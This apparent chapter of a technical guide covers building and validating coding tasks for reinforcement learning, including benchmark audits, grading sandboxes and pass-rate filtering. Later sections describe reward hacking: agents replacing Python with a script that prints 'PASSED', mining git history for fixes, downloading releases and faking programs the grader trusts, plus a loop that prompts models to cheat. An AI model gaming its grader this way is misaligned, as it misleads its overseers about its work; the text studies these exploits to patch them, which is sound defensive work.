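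Real graders, however, tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each run, the grader was perfect except for one planted fault. When it rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as when trained with a perfect grader.

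False accepts had worse effects. A grader that accepted answers close to the right one was rewarding almost every rollout by about step 50, so learning stalled. Learning also stalled when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", but the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python", the models began to write what looked like code, followed by an invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

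The error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen. In the formula, *a* is fixed, but during training it rises as the model learns what the grader accepts. A builder who measures a 3% false-accept rate on today's model should look at what the accepted wrong answers have in common, because the model can learn to produce a feature they share.

### How often the tests are wrong

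OpenAI has audited both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It chose the tasks for review differently each time, which matters for reading the results.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Size of the benchmark | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks chosen for review | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged from the instructions, tests and attempts |
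| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, with another team rechecking each fault | Investigating agents with a researcher making the final decision, and separately five engineers per task |
| Result | At least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed | 200 broken tasks by the agents' review, 249 by the engineers' |

In the first audit, OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 tasks had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the instruction never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. In total, 59.4% were flawed, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so this rate is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks in the benchmark. If all of those were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The flawed tasks had already passed a manual review in 2024, in which three developers checked each candidate task and OpenAI dropped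 any that even one of them considered seriously flawed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the second audit, estimates that about 30% of all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. No one reviewed in depth the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed in them. Engineers and agents differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and agents in 4.1%, perhaps because a missing test is harder to notice than one that rejects good code.

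Benchmarks get more scrutiny than training sets. Zhang and colleagues audited the SWE-Gym training set and found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects a correct fix. Two language models examined each assertion, the line in a test that states the expected result. If either model rated an assertion unfair, an agent wrote a different fix that still followed the issue, and the researchers counted a fault only if the tests rejected that fix when run. Two of the researchers then checked 45 of the flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed with the verdict on 33, so the true figure may be lower than 55%.

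One of these tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The issue was a request to split long results into pages in one function, but a test required the same change in a second function. In 30 of 40 rollouts, the model made the requested change and received no reward. In the only rollout that received the reward, the model had also changed the second function.

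Faulty tests were especially common in tasks that the model never solved. In a sample of 512 original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a small model failed in all eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The model learns almost nothing from tasks it never solves, so their faulty tests mostly waste computing. Dropping every task with a pass rate of zero would save that computing but leave in the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from.

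Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training the same 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited tasks were about as hard for the starting model as the original ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the gain. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a higher average across the two benchmarks than every run on original ones.

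Even after the audit, 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. This is a cautious estimate, since a patch counted as wrong only if a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. The share stayed between 19% and 36% however often the model passed the task, which a constant 3% false-accept rate can't explain. If half the rollouts on a task earn the reward and a quarter of those are wrong, then 12.5% of all rollouts are wrong but rewarded. If the grader also rejects no correct solutions, the unrewarded half are all wrong, so 62.5% of rollouts are wrong and the grader accepts one in five of them. This calculation is rough because the researchers counted distinct patches, not rollouts, but it suggests that 3% is optimistic for ordinary mined tests.

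The researchers then added tests that caught about a quarter of the false accepts, and the trained models' benchmark scores didn't detectably change. An improvement might not have shown up in those scores, though, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches.

### Where the grader runs

The simplest design runs the grader in the sandbox the agent just used. Nous Research's framework does this, giving the grader the agent's terminal and files. The grader can inspect anything the agent did, including programs still running. But the agent may have altered the software that the grader depends on. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a scripted agent that replaced Python with a script that prints "PASSED". The agent edited no source code, but the original SWE-Bench Pro grader gave it full marks.

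Leftover files can also make the grader reject honest work. In one case, an agent used git to set its changes aside and bring them back, which left compiled files with misleading timestamps. Python loaded those files, so the tests ran the old code. In 44 other runs, the grader couldn't install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. The grader can prevent both problems by deleting compiled files and restoring the files that belong to the tests.

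SWE-Bench Pro V2 grades in a fresh container. Its harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, a file that lists the edits to the repository, and applies the patch to a new copy of the task's image. The grader runs there, so altered programs and package caches stay in the old container. Prime Intellect's training library can delete the agent's sandbox before separate grading begins.

The extra container adds a few seconds of start-up time to each rollout, going by Amazon's figures. A larger drawback is that the grader can check only what the harness copies over. Harbor can grade in a separate sandbox, but it copies only the files listed in the task's settings and can't transfer running processes. If the task is to set up a database server, the agent has to save the configuration to a file, and the grader has to start the server itself.

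Correct solutions can fail for the same reason. If an agent installs a package that its code needs, the package won't be in the fresh image, and the tests will crash. The instruction should therefore state which changes the harness keeps.

A fresh container can't catch a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a library that the agent couldn't download. Dan and colleagues search the patches separately for signs of this. The agent's code still runs alongside the tests, so the deliberate attacks covered in a later section remain possible. A fresh container also doesn't fix tests that are too strict or too weak.

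Coding tasks nearly always produce a set of edited files, so grading them in a fresh container seems well worth the few seconds it takes. Tasks that depend on a live system are harder to move, so the builder may have to grade them in place with programs that the agent can't modify.

### Tests written by models

Many builders now ask a model to write the tests and then, like Zhao and colleagues, run them on the old and the fixed code. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that check misses. The researchers released 619 tasks in October 2026 with 82,579 patches written by coding agents, on average 45 correct and 89 wrong per task. A model writes a test suite for each task's issue, and the researchers run it on every patch for that task.

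| Model | Suite fails before the reference fix and passes after it | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The last column counts the tasks where the suite passed the usual before-and-after check, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 9.21%. Its lead over the other two is within the margin of error, but all three scores are clearly low. Of its suites that passed the before-and-after check, only about 16% also judged every patch correctly, so a builder who relies on that check alone will keep many bad graders.

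These models' suites were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Used as graders without filtering, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would accept up to 11% of wrong solutions and reject about 50% of correct ones. If 5% of rollouts were correct, as many as four in five rewarded rollouts would be wrong.

The same test can accept a wrong patch and reject a correct one, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on a task from the web server Caddy. The server failed to start when a user listed several network addresses in one setting. The wrong patch passed because the test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. The correct patch failed because the test required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require.

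The 9.21% is a harsh measure. One wrong verdict among more than 130 patches fails the task, and Lu and colleagues left out tasks that most models found easy. They also labelled the patches by running the official tests, which are sometimes wrong. In the Caddy example, the issue doesn't specify the order of addresses, so the model's test was arguably fairer than the official one. The researchers tried to limit this problem by first removing tasks with weak or overly specific tests.

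A builder can use their method even without their data. Before accepting a suite, the builder can collect a few dozen patches from different models, decide which are correct, and see where the suite's results differ from those judgments. Including correct patches that look different from the reference solution is important because the before-and-after check doesn't cover them.

### Replacing the warning test

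The instruction for the configuration-file task now quotes the warning that the second fail-to-pass test requires, but the warning's exact wording is unrelated to the skill the task is meant to teach.

A task in SWE-Gym has the same fault without the quotation. The issue is a request for pandas, a data analysis library, to warn users who pass JSON text directly to one of its functions, and a hidden test checks for the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight rollouts, every rollout added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the developers' wording, presumably from memory, and four others failed only because their wording was different. Training on that group rewards recall of the published code. Zhang and colleagues removed the check on wording, and 11 of the 15 rollouts that had failed only this test then passed.

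The builder of the configuration-file task can replace the exact-text test with one that checks what the library does:

```python
def test_missing_final_newline(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "app.conf"
    text = "host = db1\ntimeout = 30"

    path.write_text(text)
    with pytest.warns(UserWarning):
        assert load(path)["timeout"] == 30
    assert path.read_text() == text

    path.write_text(text + "\n")
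    with warnings.catch_warnings():
        warnings.simplefilter("error", UserWarning)
        assert load(path)["timeout"] == 30
```

The first half of the test loads a file with no final newline. It requires the right timeout and any UserWarning, and checks that the library hasn't changed the user's file. The second half loads a normal file and fails if the library issues a UserWarning. The instruction's last sentence becomes "It should also issue a UserWarning when the final newline is missing", because the test still checks the type of warning and when it appears.

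The table compares the two tests on five possible repairs, assuming that the 180 older tests accept all of them.

| Repair | Should it pass? | Exact-text test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upstream fix | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Reads the last line and warns "app.conf should end with a newline" | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Reads the last line but never warns | No | Fails | Fails |
| Reads the last line and gives the upstream warning for every file | No | Passes | Fails |
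| Gives the upstream warning, then adds the newline to the user's file | No | Passes | Fails |

The new test would accept a useless warning, such as "x". Requiring the word "newline" would prevent most such cases but would also reject a sensible message about a missing line break. For this task, rejecting sensible messages is the worse problem, because a model gains nothing by writing a useless one. If other programs searched for the exact text, the wording would be part of the library's behaviour, and the builder should keep the old test and quote the text in the instruction.

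## Test runs with reference solutions and reference models

The configuration-file task now has an image, an instruction, a reference solution and a grader. The builder still has to find out whether these parts work together and whether a model can learn from the task. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest resources, because a task that fails one needs repair before the more demanding checks can reveal much.

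The time a check takes depends mainly on whether it needs a model. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 rollouts in *LEGO-RL*, a framework for training coding agents. Starting the sandbox and grading the result took 58 seconds on average, while the agent worked for 14 minutes. The table uses these times.

| Check | Sandbox time | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | 1 minute | Missing packages, a crashing grader, tests that nothing can pass | Tests that reject other correct solutions |
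| An empty submission fails | 1 minute | Tests that don't exercise the change, a grader that passes everything | Tests that accept a wrong solution |
| Both results hold over five runs | 10 minutes | Tests that often give different results | Tests that rarely do |
| Someone solves the task from the instruction alone | 15 minutes for a model, often longer for a person | Missing facts, contradictions | Faults that the solver happened to avoid |
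| Reference models pass at a useful rate | 16 hours for 64 rollouts | Tasks too easy or too hard to learn from | Dishonest passes and undeserved failures, unless someone reads the rollouts |

### Checks that need no model

The reference solution should go through the same steps as an agent's work, from a fresh sandbox to the saved patch to the grader. If it fails, the fault is in the image, the grader or the solution itself.

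Grading an empty submission shows whether the grader gives credit when no work has been done. Du and colleagues found that about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had grader code that wrongly applied the reference patch. If a grader applies the patch before running the tests, every submission passes, including an empty one.

The empty submission also has to fail because the tests ran and failed. Git rejects an empty patch, so a harness may record a reward of 0 without running any tests. A patch that adds only a comment avoids this. The builder should then confirm in the log that the fail-to-pass tests ran and that they failed because the code gave the expected wrong answers.

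These two checks are practical even for very large collections. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes applying them to about 236,000 commits. The checks, together with filters for popularity and code quality, left 30,000 to 60,000 tasks.

The checks should run on the system that will be used for training. Microsoft AI tested an empty patch and the reference patch several times each in its training sandbox for 745,452 candidates with usable tests, and only 265,617 candidates passed. Some reference patches had worked where the environments were built but failed under the training cluster's network rules, memory limits or timeouts.

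### Five runs before and after the fix

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 500 tasks, many of which need information from outside the repository or changes across many files. An agent installed each project, and the researchers turned its successful commands into a Dockerfile. They built the image from that file and ran the relevant tests five times.

Before the reference patch, the fail-to-pass tests had to fail and the pass-to-pass tests had to pass. After the patch, all the tests had to pass. The researchers discarded any task with unstable results, an incomplete setup or a test whose result didn't change as expected. For the configuration-file task, every run must produce 2 failures and 180 passes on the old code, and 182 passes on the fixed code.

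| Kind of task in BeyondSWE | Candidates | Stable when run | Kept after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix that needs information from another repository | About 3,000 | About 800 | 200 |
| Fix that needs scientific or engineering knowledge | About 800 | About 200 | 72 |
| Move to a new version of a dependency | About 7,000 | About 1,000 | 178 |

The remaining 50 tasks require writing a whole repository from a specification. They have no old code to test, so Chen and colleagues ran the tests on the original repository and manually checked the tests whose expected results depended on the specification.

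Building and running the environments removed 73% to 86% of the candidates in the table, and human review then removed 64% to 82% of the rest. Some of the tasks that reviewers rejected worked but didn't fit the benchmark, such as a minor version change presented as a migration. For the scientific tasks, three experts had to agree that the problem needed specialist knowledge and that the error message didn't reveal the solution. Reviewers also rejected tasks for faults that running the reference solution can't find: instructions that left out necessary information, revealed the solution or didn't match the reference patch.

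Five runs reliably catch only fairly unstable tests. A test that fails one time in ten still passes five times in a row 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a test that fails one time in twenty, the builder would need 59 runs. That many runs is probably excessive for a training task, since occasional random errors do little harm, but it may be worthwhile for a benchmark that compares models whose scores differ by a point or two.

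### Trial solutions and blind attempts

Builders can also test the grader on solutions written for that purpose. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for video games, requires that a second correct implementation pass and that a naive one with common mistakes fail. Its builders also remove one capability at a time from a correct solution and check that the grader detects the loss. Of roughly 200 ideas, 122 passed these checks and an agent's review, and people accepted 72. For the configuration-file task, the five repairs used to compare the old and new warning tests would serve as such solutions.

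*Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark of building repositories from scratch, describes a similar process that starts with a model's solution. After a frontier agent solves the task, validators break a required behaviour in its solution, empty the workspace or add a forbidden shortcut. The grader must reject every altered version. The validators repeat the process until they find no defects in a round. They found a test suite that did not enforce a stated ban on input and output, and a set of tools that included the original implementation, which an agent could have consulted.

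In a blind attempt, the solver gets only what the agent will get. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, two people complete each task and check that the instruction is sufficient and the scoring is fair. Several frontier agents then try it, which can reveal solutions the task's author didn't expect. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route can earn credit.

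A model can do this more cheaply. In *ProgAgent* (2026), which covers training models to combine tools, an independent agent writes and runs its own solution, then checks whether the tools, starting data and grader agree with the instruction. If the agent finds a problem, the builders repair the task and check it again. However, when a task comes from public code, a model's success is weak evidence that the instruction is complete, because the model may remember a detail that the instruction leaves out, as GPT-5.2 did with the edit_only parameter. A person unfamiliar with the project is a better test. A later section describes how Dan and colleagues used blind re-implementation to audit SWE-Bench Pro.

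### Why the pass rate matters

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training algorithm that scores each rollout against others of the same task. The score is called the advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for rollout *i*. Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

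Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure −0.26. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the group teaches nothing. (In that case the standard deviation is also 0, and Du and colleagues add a millionth to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

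Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes great weight. A lone success in 64 attempts has an advantage of 7.9, and if it is a false accept, training pushes the model strongly towards a wrong solution. Senghaas and colleagues leave out the division, which gives rare successes much less extra weight. A lone success in 16 then has an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group.

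Unstable tests can give different rewards to equally correct rollouts. If a model always solves a task but one test fails at random in 5% of runs, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain at least one correct rollout with a reward of 0. Training then discourages those correct rollouts.

The next table gives the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
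|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |

A task with a 2% pass rate is therefore useful only to a builder who can afford large groups. At the $7.50 per rollout that Erdil and colleagues assumed, a group of 128 costs $960 and contains two or three successes on average.

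### Thresholds and published rules

Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The second standard is looser, since one success in 128 is only 0.8%. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable as the model improves. A builder might then drop a task once it reaches about 70%. Groups of rollouts at 70% nearly always contain both successes and failures, so the reason for dropping such a task must be that harder tasks make better use of compute.

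Published training reports give more exact rules. One of them, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), describes a training framework tested on SWE-smith's artificial bugs.

| Report | Model that measured difficulty | Rollouts per task | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | The model in training | 16, then 112 more | Continue if 5% to 80% of the first 16 pass; train if 10% to 80% of all 128 pass |
| Senghaas and colleagues | Small Qwen3 models, then the model in training | 8 or 16 beforehand, 16 in training | Skip groups that all pass or all fail; stop using a problem once every rollout passes |
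| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | Keep tasks solved one to three times |
| *ProgAgent* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 at each of four task sizes | Keep tasks with a pass rate above 0% and below 80% at every size |
| *Agent Lightning v1.0* | Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Drop tasks solved every time; keep those with mixed results |

Microsoft AI's rule is much stricter than the interviewees' minimum. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 28% chance of getting past the first 16 rollouts, but almost no chance of then getting the 13 successes in 128 that the rule requires. The advantage is that Microsoft AI runs only 16 rollouts on most unsuitable problems.

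Four rollouts take even less compute, but filtering with so few discards many good tasks. A task that the model solves 10% of the time has only a 34% chance of giving a mixed result in four attempts. Losing good tasks matters less when there are many candidates. Du and colleagues started with 21,681 working tasks and kept 2,699, while *ProgAgent* had only 250 candidates and lost 35. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a model called ROME, describes cutting about 60,000 candidates to about 2,000 of moderate difficulty, based on the pass rates of several models.

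A pass rate depends on the model and the harness as well as the task. Before Du and colleagues trained their model, it scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 57.2% in another. Ideally, the builder should measure difficulty with the model and harness that will be used in training. A rough match can still work. Du and colleagues screened their tasks with a different model in one harness, and their trained model still gained 5.8 to 9.4 points in three harnesses.

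### Whether filtering helps

Du and colleagues tested their rule by training the same model on different sets of 951 tasks. In the unscreened pool, the reference model never solved 72.7% of tasks and always solved 13.4%. After training on a random sample from that pool, the model scored the same on held-out problems as it had before training. Training on screened tasks raised its score to an average of 67.1% after the warm-up period. When they split the screened tasks into halves by difficulty, training on one half gave 67.0% and training on the other gave 64.0%, so difficulty mattered even among screened tasks.

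Zhang and colleagues' experiment on SWE-Gym, covered in the previous section, was less encouraging. Replacing the never-solved tasks raised the share of groups with mixed rewards from 61.6% to 70.8%, but the new set gave no more improvement on average than the original. Auditing the tests worked better, even though only 65.9% of groups had mixed rewards.

The starting sets probably explain much of the difference. In the pool that Du and colleagues sampled, the reference model always passed or always failed about 86% of the tasks, whereas never-solved tasks made up only 15% of Zhang and colleagues' original set. Filtering by pass rate seems to help when most rollouts would otherwise be wasted. Once most groups are informative, correct rewards matter more than further filtering.

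Filtering tasks for quality can also help. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that explores each task's environment and judges whether the instruction is clear and matches the tests. Training on the tasks it approved improved scores on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, while scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a judge that also reads a solver's rollouts, which can show the reasons for a task's pass rate.

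Any filter goes out of date as the model improves. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the third, mostly because there were more tasks that the model solved on every attempt. The builder should therefore measure pass rates again during training. Senghaas and colleagues do this continuously, sorting problems into easy, normal and hard pools and choosing how many to draw from each.

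### Reading a zero

A task can be solvable even if every attempt at it fails. When there are no successes, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate at three divided by the number of attempts. For 64 attempts, that limit is about 4.7%, which is above many builders' minimum success rate. With four attempts, a model that solves a task half the time will still fail every attempt about 6% of the time.

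More attempts would narrow the estimate, but reading a few rollouts is usually quicker and can also reveal the cause.

| Cause | What the rollouts look like | How to confirm it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible as written | Sensible solutions fail the same hidden test | Compare the test with the instruction, or ask a person to solve the task blind | State the requirement or change the test |
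| Broken environment | Rollouts stop early, or every test crashes | Run the reference solution again in the training sandbox | Repair the environment and repeat all the checks |
| Out of time | Rollouts reach the limit with work unfinished | Give a few rollouts a much longer limit | Raise the limit or make the task smaller |
| Too hard | The failures differ, and some get part of the way | A stronger model or a person solves it | Keep it for later in training |

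The builder should check a never-solved task for faults before blaming the model, since most of SWE-Gym's never-solved tasks had faulty tests. When Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to task instructions, the model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. The average did not change on unchanged tasks that they measured again. Adding one sentence to the instructions for a task from the moto library raised its successes from zero to seven.

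Microsoft AI checks its mathematics problems for wrong reference answers. If its strongest model rarely matches the reference answer, a judge compares that answer with the model's most common answer, shown in random order. Microsoft AI drops the problem if the judge prefers the model's answer, and otherwise keeps it as a hard problem. This check helps only if the judge can recognise the right answer to a problem that the strongest model usually gets wrong.

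Environment faults often affect many tasks at once. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. A problem with the task setup had kept all but 60 of the 172 rollouts from reaching the grader. In another run, all 1,024 rollouts ended after one turn because the harness couldn't read the model's tool calls.

Some low pass rates come from habits the model learned in other sandboxes. *K2-Horizon* describes a model that had learned to look for its repository in /workspace. When the repository was elsewhere and the instruction didn't give its location, the model used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%.

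The builder should also check why each rollout ended before counting it as a failure. Du and colleagues exclude timeouts and failed setups from training, which removed 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts depending on the harness. They keep the grader's result when a model uses up its allowed turns or tokens. Under these rules, a task on which every rollout times out supplies no training data, though counting the timeouts as failures would make it look very hard.

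Unsolved tasks are worth keeping if they are merely too hard. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, previously unsolved tasks that had passed the audit later earned a reward in 7.6% of rollouts, compared with 0.8% for those with faulty tests. Dropping every unsolved task would discard the sound ones along with the faulty ones. A builder can at least confirm that a task is feasible by having a person solve it blind, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested.

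### Reading a sudden jump

A single task's pass rate varies widely when it is measured with few rollouts. If a model always has a 50% chance of solving a task, two measurements of eight rollouts each will typically differ by about 25 percentage points. Du and colleagues saw the pass rate rise on 1,135 tasks and fall on 471 between the first and last passes of one training run. The median rise was also 25 points, so they didn't treat the change on any one task as proof of learning.

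If scores jump across many tasks within a few training steps, the builder should first look for an exploit. A 20-point jump at the model developer Poolside came from one, as the next section describes. The builder should compare successful rollouts from before and after the jump and look for a new action that many of the later ones share. Changes to the grader, image or harness at about the same time could also have caused the jump.

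*The Verification Horizon* reports that rollouts that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. If this behaviour spread, the pass rate would rise even if the model got no better at programming. But rollouts that tampered with the grading program passed only 41.5% of the time, so some attempts to cheat won't show up as a jump in the pass rate.

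Rising reward isn't evidence of better training. Zhang and colleagues compared training sets and found that the one filtered by pass rate produced the highest training reward but weak results on held-out problems. A builder who sees reward jump should check whether scores also rose on problems with separate graders.

### Three passes in 64

Suppose the configuration-file task passes every check that needs no model, and the builder then runs 64 rollouts with the model the task is meant to train. Three of them pass (4.7%), though the true pass rate could be from about 1% to 13%. A rate this low is surprising for a bug with a four-line fix, so the builder reads the rollouts.

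| Rollouts | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repaired split_lines, an internal function that load() and load_many() share | Passed |
| 1 | Repaired load() and load_many() separately | Passed |
| 49 | Repaired only load() | Failed the test of the timeout |
| 8 | Repaired the reading but warned about every file | Failed the test of the warning |
| 4 | Reached the 30-minute limit without a working repair | Failed both tests |

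The timeout test reads its file with load_many(), which loads several files at once. When writing the instruction, the builder made sure to state the expected timeout but didn't notice that the instruction mentioned only load(). The reference solution passes because it repairs the function that load() and load_many() share.

The 49 rollouts did what the instruction asked, and training on the task as it is would discourage that, even though one could argue that a careful programmer would have found the shared cause. A rule based only on pass rate might still keep the task unchanged, because the three passes are legitimate and 4.7% is above the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

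The builder changes the instruction to say that both load() and load_many() drop the last line, which still doesn't reveal where the fault is. The code and tests are unchanged, so the earlier checks don't need repeating. In 16 new rollouts, 10 pass. The true pass rate could still be anywhere from 35% to 85%, but a group of 16 is now likely to include both successes and failures, so the builder keeps the task.

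## Finding and patching exploits

The test runs showed that honest work on the configuration-file task can earn the reward. The builder also needs to know what else can earn it, because training makes any rewarded behaviour more common, even if it is very rare at first. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes how the company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using the word "Tuesday". The share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16% before training to 47.7% after 100 training steps.

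### Four kinds of exploit

The repair depends mostly on what the exploit uses.

| What the exploit uses | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An answer left in the environment | The git history contains the fix | Delete it from the image and look for other copies |
| An answer online | The agent downloads a later release of the library | Close the network, or open it only to approved addresses |
| Something the grader trusts | The agent replaces a program that the grader runs | Grade elsewhere, and copy over only the files the task asks for |
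| Gaps in the tests | The patch works only for the inputs in the tests | Add tests with other inputs |

Answers left in the environment are easy to remove once someone notices them. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B 60 times on SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the full git history and an open network. The agent passed 39 times, but an audit found it had cheated in 19 runs. It had found the commit with the fix in 17 of them, read the hidden tests in 13 and fetched source code online in 7, often doing more than one of these in the same run. When the researchers deleted the later git history and blocked outgoing traffic, the audit found no cheating, and the agent passed 30 times.

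Training sets have the same leaks. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 models leaked answers through git logs, though they don't explain how they counted.

Tampering is possible whenever the grader relies on something the agent can change. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, in which the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by replacing the program that lists resolutions, installing empty packages with the right names, or starting a dummy process that looked like the display. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the other two available. Grading in a fresh container stops much of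 this, but a tampered file can still be copied into it with the agent's work.

Some solutions are deliberately fitted to the tests, such as a patch that handles only the exact value a test uses. Others are honest attempts that miss a case no test covers. Both need the same repair, because the grader checks only the result.

### Poolside's 20-point jump

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, May 2026) describes a training run for Poolside's coding model Laguna M.1. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20 points to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump similarly, so the team suspected reward hacking.

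The task images held each repository at the commit before the fix, but the git history still contained later commits, up to the day someone copied the repository. The agent searched this history for words from the task, found the commit with the fix and displayed it. Poolside deleted all history outside the current branch. It found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and in the build files for SWE-PolyBench. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other branches but kept some tags, which are labels that can also lead to later commits.

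The agent could still look for the original project on GitHub. Blocking the site was awkward because the harness used it to install the agent program and the graders' dependencies, and because agents can legitimately read a dependency's source code there. Even so, the block was effective on the SWE-bench family, whose tasks all come from public repositories.

The agent then looked in web archives, on the code-hosting site Bitbucket and in package registries. In one run, it tried to download a published release of astropy, an astronomy library, to read the file it was supposed to repair. Some of these attempts failed, but each new block left other places to search.

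Blocking all network access would end such searches, but some tasks need the network, such as a Terminal-Bench task that requires a video from YouTube. Some searches are hard to classify as cheating. For a task about path tracing, a way of rendering images, the agent found a similar small program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it, as programmers often do.

Poolside therefore added a sentence to the instruction forbidding the agent to use online solutions or copy from the git history. In early tests, this reduced cheating but didn't end it. It also made penalties fairer, because the instruction now stated the rule. The team is also developing model judges to detect known kinds of cheating, while people and other agents read sampled rollouts to find new kinds.

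A prohibition can backfire in a weak model. Prime Intellect ran another experiment with a hidden reward for the word "silver". The one-billion-parameter model began using the word regularly after 64 steps with no special instruction, but after only 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals. Perhaps mentioning metals raised the probability of "silver" more than "do not" lowered it. A larger coding model may follow such an instruction much better, but the builder should measure its effect.

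### The hacker-fixer loop

Poolside found its exploits after a model had learned to use them. Zhong and colleagues looked for exploits in advance by asking models to cheat. They gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections, told the models to pass without doing the work, and hid the graders' code from them. A model judge separated exploits from honest solutions and identified 3,632 successful exploits on 323 tasks (16%). The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. They released the tasks and rollouts as Terminal Wrench.

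Many tasks had several exploits, so one round of patching was unlikely to be enough. The researchers built a loop with three models, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver.

1. **Check the original task.** The solver gets up to four honest attempts. The loop excludes the task if they all fail.
2. **Attack.** The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task, and can read its earlier failures. If none works, the loop ends.
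3. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits a copy of the grader to reject it. If the fixer decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it makes no change.
4. **Confirm.** The solver attempts the task with the edited grader. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The loop then starts a new attack on the patched grader, for up to ten rounds.

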